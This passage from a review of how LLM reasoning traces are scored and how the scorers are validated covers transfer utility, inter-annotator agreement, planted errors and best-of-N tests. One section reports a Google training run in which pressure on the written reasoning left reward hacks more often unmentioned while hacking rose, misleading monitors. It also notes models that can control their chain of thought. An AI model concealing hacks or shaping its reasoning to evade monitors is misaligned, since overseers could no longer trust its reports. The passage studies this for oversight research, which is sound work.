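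Their main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the weaker models' average accuracy over all the cut-off points. If the weaker models are right 20%, 40%, 80% and 100% of the time at four evenly spaced points, the score is 60%. A trace that opened with "The answer is 10" would score very well on this measure. A second-order measure therefore records how evenly the weaker models' first successes are spread along the traces. It is low if nearly all of them occur at the same point.

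The study covered 84,396 traces from 12 open-weight models on competition mathematics, GPQA and logic puzzles from a law school admissions test. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for first-order transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
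| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues state that the traces of the most accurate and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer. This is true of gpt-oss-120b, but Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four most accurate models and ranked first and third for transfer. They report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer, but across the overall ranks of the 12 models it is only about −0.17. Transfer is more clearly related to length, since the three models with the longest traces ranked in the top three for transfer.

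Long traces might help because they contain the answer earlier or more often, so the researchers repeated the test using only openings in which the correct answer had not yet appeared. The new rankings agreed well with the original ones (average correlation 0.84) and remained fairly similar after a correction for length (0.73). Concise traces probably leave out steps that a strong model can do without but a weaker one can't. This matters for oversight because developers may want a cheap model to monitor a stronger one. Transfer utility helped predict how well weak monitors could verify traces in mathematics and logic, though less so for traces that relied on facts.

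Like SR, transfer utility measures what a reader can get out of the text. If a model had memorised the tank problem and wrote trace A for show, the trace would still give a weaker model everything it needed to solve the problem.

### Training that changes what the trace reveals

The relationship between a trace and a model's behaviour can also change during training. Google described an example in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which covers its safety work on the new model. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests but does not work in general.

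The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, even though the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone judging the model by the shortcuts it openly discussed. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

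If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop in suspicious words would then mostly reflect a change in how the model wrote about its hacks. A monitor that looked for any mention of a hack would still have caught most of them, but one that relied on the amount of suspicious language would have wrongly indicated that hacking had fallen.

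Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. It also had a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the model's thoughts. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the written reasoning caused the decline. Google uses the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

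The rewards for CIR and SR also influence what a model writes in its trace, although they favour informative reasoning and do not penalise particular admissions. A model trained on them could learn to write reasoning that actually leads to its answer while still omitting an influence that neither measure is designed to detect, such as a planted hint.

Some models can also change their reasoning text when asked. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark that measures how well models can control what they write in their chain of thought. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark did not exist yet. This ability makes the absence of suspicious text weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, though it doesn't show that a model hides anything in ordinary use.

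## How the evaluators themselves are validated

Before relying on a score for reasoning, researchers need evidence that it measures what its designers intended. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of evidence, using terms from the theory of testing.

A score has content validity if it covers the quality in question. A score based only on the arithmetic in a medical trace would lack it, since most medical reasoning is not arithmetic. A score has criterion validity if it agrees with a trusted standard, such as labels from experts. Construct validity concerns qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as "good reasoning". To support a claim that a score measures such a quality, researchers show that it behaves as expected. For example, it should fall when the reasoning gets worse and hardly change when someone only rewords it.

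Researchers mostly use four tests to validate an evaluator. They compare its scores with human judgements, correlate the scores with the accuracy of final answers, plant errors in traces to see whether the evaluator detects them, or use the scores to choose the best of several attempts.

### Agreement with people

Human labels are a good standard only if different people would give similar ones. For the physics solutions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, physicists supplied one set of labels and a debate between two language models supplied another. The table shows how often the two sets agreed. It also gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

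κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

| Judgement | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 95.6% | 54% | 0.90 |
| Does the reasoning contain an error? | 79.3% | 50% | 0.58 |
| Which step contains the first error? | 51.4% | 15.1% | 0.43 |

The chance figure in the last row comes from the study and covers only solutions where both sides named a step. The other two chance figures are estimates based on the assumption that both sides used each label as often as it appears in the final data.

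Agreement was much lower on the reasoning than on the answer. When two careful readings agree on the step only half the time, a small difference between two evaluators' localisation scores is weak evidence that one is better. The lead author also set a label for 42 of the 237 solutions, so on the disputed cases an evaluator's score partly measures its agreement with one person.

People disagreed with one another in much the same way. In a pilot, six annotators labelled 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on the answer, 85.9% on whether there was an error and 43.4% on the exact step, or 64.3% if a difference of one step counted as agreement. They disagreed most often about how to treat ideas that the model explored and then dropped. The long traces of thinking models contain many such passages, so people may agree even less when they label those traces.

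Annotators can also agree often because they give almost every solution the same rating. In the pilot, 92.2% of the 103 coherence ratings had the same value. Two people who each picked that value at random 92.2% of the time would agree on at least 85% of solutions. The researchers dropped this rating because it carried almost no information. They also dropped a classification of error types, in which two categories accounted for 74.5% of the judgements.

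Pass-or-fail grading of proofs has a similar problem. The experts who graded the 435 competition proofs in ProofBench passed only 94. A grader that failed every proof would agree with the experts 78.4% of the time, but its κ would be 0. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) uses this baseline and reports a κ of 0.609 to 0.730 for cheap language-model judges on the same proofs. The judges did about as well on a second benchmark, at 0.604 to 0.717, so the result does not depend on one set of labels.

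Experts can agree closely if they settle on shared rules first. Ma and colleagues put ProofBench's five graders through a calibration phase and gave 41% of the proofs to more than one of them. On a scale from 0 to 7, the grades for these shared proofs were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, which is a rough ceiling on how often an automated grader could match an expert that closely. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, o3 came within one point of the experts' grade on 76.5% of proofs.

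Which grader looks best can also depend on the measure. In the same study, o3 with both documents had the smallest average error, but GPT-5 with only the marking scheme agreed slightly better with the experts' ranking of the proofs (a rank correlation of 0.536 compared with 0.502).

Researchers usually settle disagreements between experts before they test an evaluator. Gonzalez and colleagues gave each problem to two experts where possible and called in a third if they disagreed. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts graded 48 solutions separately and then agreed on a single grade for each. A consensus grade removes careless mistakes, but it hides how uncertain the experts were unless the study also reports their initial grades.

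The evidence for the judge behind the Filtered Reasoning Score (FRS) is harder to interpret. Pathak and colleagues had ten people rate 500 traces on the judge's four dimensions, which gave 2,000 pairs of human and judge ratings. The rank correlation between people and judge was 0.73, and 78% of the pairs differed by at most one point. This percentage is hard to compare with ProofBench's 87.5% because the FRS judge's scale has only five values. Two ratings chosen at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time on this scale and 34% of the time on ProofBench's.

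Only one person rated each trace, so the study can't show whether 0.73 is close to how well people agree with one another. The judge and the raters both saw the correct answer. If both gave lower marks to traces that reached a wrong answer, some of their agreement came from the answers and not from the reasoning.

### Correlation with the accuracy of answers

Expert labels are expensive, but benchmarks already come with answer keys, so Kim and Yang compared TRACE, their score for the structure of an argument, with accuracy. They ran seven models on 39 benchmarks, using up to 100 questions from each, and calculated the average TRACE score and the accuracy for each of the 273 combinations of model and benchmark. The correlation between the two was 0.741 (95% confidence interval 0.683 to 0.791). Trace length correlated much more weakly with accuracy, at −0.147.

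Given this result, a clearly higher average TRACE score on similar questions gives some reason to expect more right answers. Because the score does not use the answer key, it could be useful where no key exists.

But the test can't show that TRACE measures sound reasoning, because the argument is circular. Researchers score reasoning because judging by accuracy wrongly passes trace B of the tank problem, whose two errors cancel, and wrongly fails trace D, which reasons soundly and then reports the wrong number. If accuracy is the standard, a scorer is penalised for marking B down and for recognising that D's argument is sound. With a correlation of 1, anyone could calculate the average scores from the accuracy figures, so the scores would add nothing, while a lower correlation could just reflect noise.

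In one of Kim and Yang's examples, gpt-oss-20b correctly diagnosed a young man with schizophreniform disorder, but it kept hedging between alternatives, and its trace scored only 0.42. Kim and Yang present such low scores as a useful warning of brittle reasoning, but in their correlation test a right answer with a low score counts against TRACE. In another example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86 for a well-organised argument about the chemistry of oxygen that rested on a false premise and reached the wrong answer.

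The argument is more circular because Kim and Yang used benchmark accuracy to choose TRACE's good and bad transitions and to help set the weights of its two parts. If they designed and tested TRACE on the same 39 benchmarks, as the description suggests, the 0.741 correlation partly reflects how well the rules fit those benchmarks. A stricter test would be to choose the rules using some benchmarks and measure the correlation on others.

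Averaging over whole benchmarks can also create a correlation that doesn't hold for individual traces. Easy questions tend to produce both right answers and direct reasoning, so differences in difficulty may explain much of the correlation. On the AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right 92% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 32%, but their average TRACE scores were almost identical, at 0.581 and 0.582. The models' scores followed their accuracy more closely on GPQA. Individual traces with right answers scored on average only 0.038 to 0.071 higher than those with wrong answers, depending on the subject.

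To show that a score adds information beyond accuracy, researchers have to test it against an outcome that accuracy does not predict. Pathak and colleagues tried this with 54 model-benchmark pairs. For each pair, they measured how much better the reasoning was in the model's most confident trace than in a random one. FRS correlated with this gain at 0.49, while accuracy did not predict it significantly. Some of the correlation is probably built in, because both FRS and the gain rise when confident traces contain good reasoning. Both measures also relied on the same judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the gain instead, the correlation fell to 0.367 but remained above zero (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.56).

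### Planted errors

Researchers can also produce labels cheaply by damaging traces on purpose. Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, used this method to test a score called MarODE, which averages three parts:

- Coherence measures whether steps are most similar in meaning to the steps next to them, using random walks between steps.
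- Quality rewards traces that do not repeat themselves and whose steps keep agreeing with the step before. A differential equation raises a running value when neighbouring steps agree and lowers it when they conflict.
- Evidence alignment measures whether the steps agree with the source material.

Five language models wrote traces about 8,600 political claims. A program then made up to six changes to each trace, chosen from 14 kinds. It might reorder the steps, repeat one, swap a key concept, add an irrelevant sentence or insert stray hyphens. The quality label depended only on the number of changes:

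label = 1 − 0.1 × number of changes.

Nandi and colleagues compared the scores with these labels using Somers' D. Among pairs of traces with different labels, this is the share that a score orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. MarODE's D was between 0.24 and 0.29 for the five models' traces. If there are no ties, a D of 0.29 means that MarODE ordered about 65% of the pairs correctly. An LLM judge did little better than chance, with a D of 0.03 to 0.04.

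According to Nandi and colleagues, ROSCOE, the older set of similarity and entailment scores, had matched the labels perfectly on many datasets with errors planted by its own designers. On the new set of errors, its average D was only 0.06 to 0.10, so a metric's success on its designers' planted errors may not carry over to other errors. MarODE may have a similar advantage on its designers' test, since it measures step order and repetition, and the planted changes include reordering and duplication.

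The labels are also crude. A stray hyphen lowers the label by 0.1, as much as swapping the central concept does, so a scorer that rightly ignored the hyphen would lose credit. Undamaged traces received the top label even if they already had flaws. The models wrote these traces to justify a verdict given in the prompt rather than to work out an answer.

Planted errors can differ from natural ones in how they fit the surrounding text. If a program changes the first 40 in trace A to 50 and leaves the rest alone, the trace reads "60 − 20 = 50. 40 / 4 = 10." A scorer could detect the error without checking the subtraction, because the 40 doesn't match the previous result. A model that makes the mistake itself will often carry it forward and write "50 / 4 = 12.5", which is consistent with the error and makes it harder to detect. Partly for this reason, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* used only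 errors that models had made themselves. ReCEval's scores correlated far better with inserted errors than with human ratings of model-written reasoning.

Nandi and colleagues also had three experts rate 600 traces from four existing datasets. MarODE's D against these ratings ranged from 0.17 to 0.34. Its scores matched the experts' ratings most closely on three datasets, while ReCEval did better on the fourth, a set of commonsense questions. The expert ratings are better evidence than the planted errors, but MarODE's agreement with them is only modest.

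Ryan and colleagues suggest a useful improvement, which is to test harmful and harmless changes together. They define two measures:

sensitivity = share of damaged texts that score lower than the original

stability = 1 − average change in score after a harmless edit

For trace A, the damaged version might contain "60 − 20 = 50", and the harmless version might say "Taking 20 from 60 leaves 40". A scorer that gives every version the same score is perfectly stable but has no sensitivity, while one that lowers its score after any edit is sensitive but not stable. Ryan and colleagues applied these two measures to tasks such as simplifying sentences and planning trips, but they suit reasoning traces equally well.

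Stable scores are weak evidence of validity. Pathak and colleagues point out that their reasoning score stabilizes with fewer problems than accuracy does. With 25 problems, accuracy varied by roughly 9 percentage points and the reasoning score by less than 4. But accuracy scores each problem as either 0 or 100, so a model that is right 70% of the time will vary by about 9 points on 25 problems for that reason alone. A score that allows values in between usually varies less, whatever it measures.

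### Choosing the best of several attempts

In a best-of-N test, a model writes N traces for each problem and the scorer picks one. Researchers report how often the chosen trace has the right answer. This directly tests one of the main uses of a scorer, but Lee and Hockenmaier treat it as a test of utility because its result depends on the final answer.

If a scorer chooses among the four tank traces, picking B counts as a success even though its steps are wrong, and picking D counts as a failure even though its argument is sound. A scorer could also get a perfect result by solving the problem itself and picking any trace that reports 10, without checking any steps. Success therefore does not show that the scorer can judge validity. Failure can be misleading too, because no scorer can succeed when all N answers are wrong.

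The test is stronger evidence of validity when experts grade the chosen reasoning, as they did for ProofGrader, Ma and colleagues' best grader. In expert grades, the proofs ProofGrader chose closed 78% of the gap between the proofs chosen by a grader that only marks proofs correct or incorrect and the best proofs available. The experts graded the argument as well as the answer, so a right answer with a bad argument would not have earned full marks. The test still checks only a grader's top choice, so a grader could do well on it while ranking the weaker proofs badly.

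### From one criterion to another

Researchers often validate a scorer on one criterion and then use it for another. The table lists the tests on which Lee and Hockenmaier base their comparison of evaluators across criteria.

| Criteria | Tests | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness and validity | REVEAL, a set of labelled traces on commonsense questions | Weak |
| Validity and coherence | Two classes of error in PRMBench: contradictory steps and missing conditions | Strong |
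| Validity and utility | ProcessBench and best-of-N | Partial (R² = 0.69) |

On REVEAL, a natural language inference classifier did well on groundedness but scored more than 10 points below LLM judges on validity. This casts doubt on using ready-made classifiers of this type to judge validity, as ROSCOE and ReCEval do.

An R² of 0.69 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83, so evaluators that were good at finding errors were usually also good at picking right answers. But among PRMs built on the same base model, those trained on utility labels were significantly worse at finding errors than those trained on validity labels. Selecting training examples that scored well on both criteria produced a strong PRM, which suggests that the two kinds of labels complement each other.

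These comparisons are between evaluators, and a more capable model may do better on both tests simply because it is more capable. A strong correlation therefore does not show that two scores would agree about a particular trace.

Pathak and colleagues directly compared the scores from a PRM with those from their rubric judge. Across all traces, the correlation was only 0.15, so the two scorers cannot both be measuring the same quality well. When the researchers kept only the most confident traces, the correlation rose to 0.78. They conclude that the predictive power of FRS comes from the confidence filter, not the choice of scorer.

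The filter may raise the correlation by widening the differences in scores. The models' average scores from the rubric judge ranged from 40.1 to 85.7 in the most confident half of the traces, and from 26.3 to 88.5 in the most confident tenth. Two scorers can agree that a clean solution is better than an endless loop and still disagree about most ordinary traces. The correlation of 0.78 is therefore weak support for using a PRM in place of a rubric judge on unfiltered traces.
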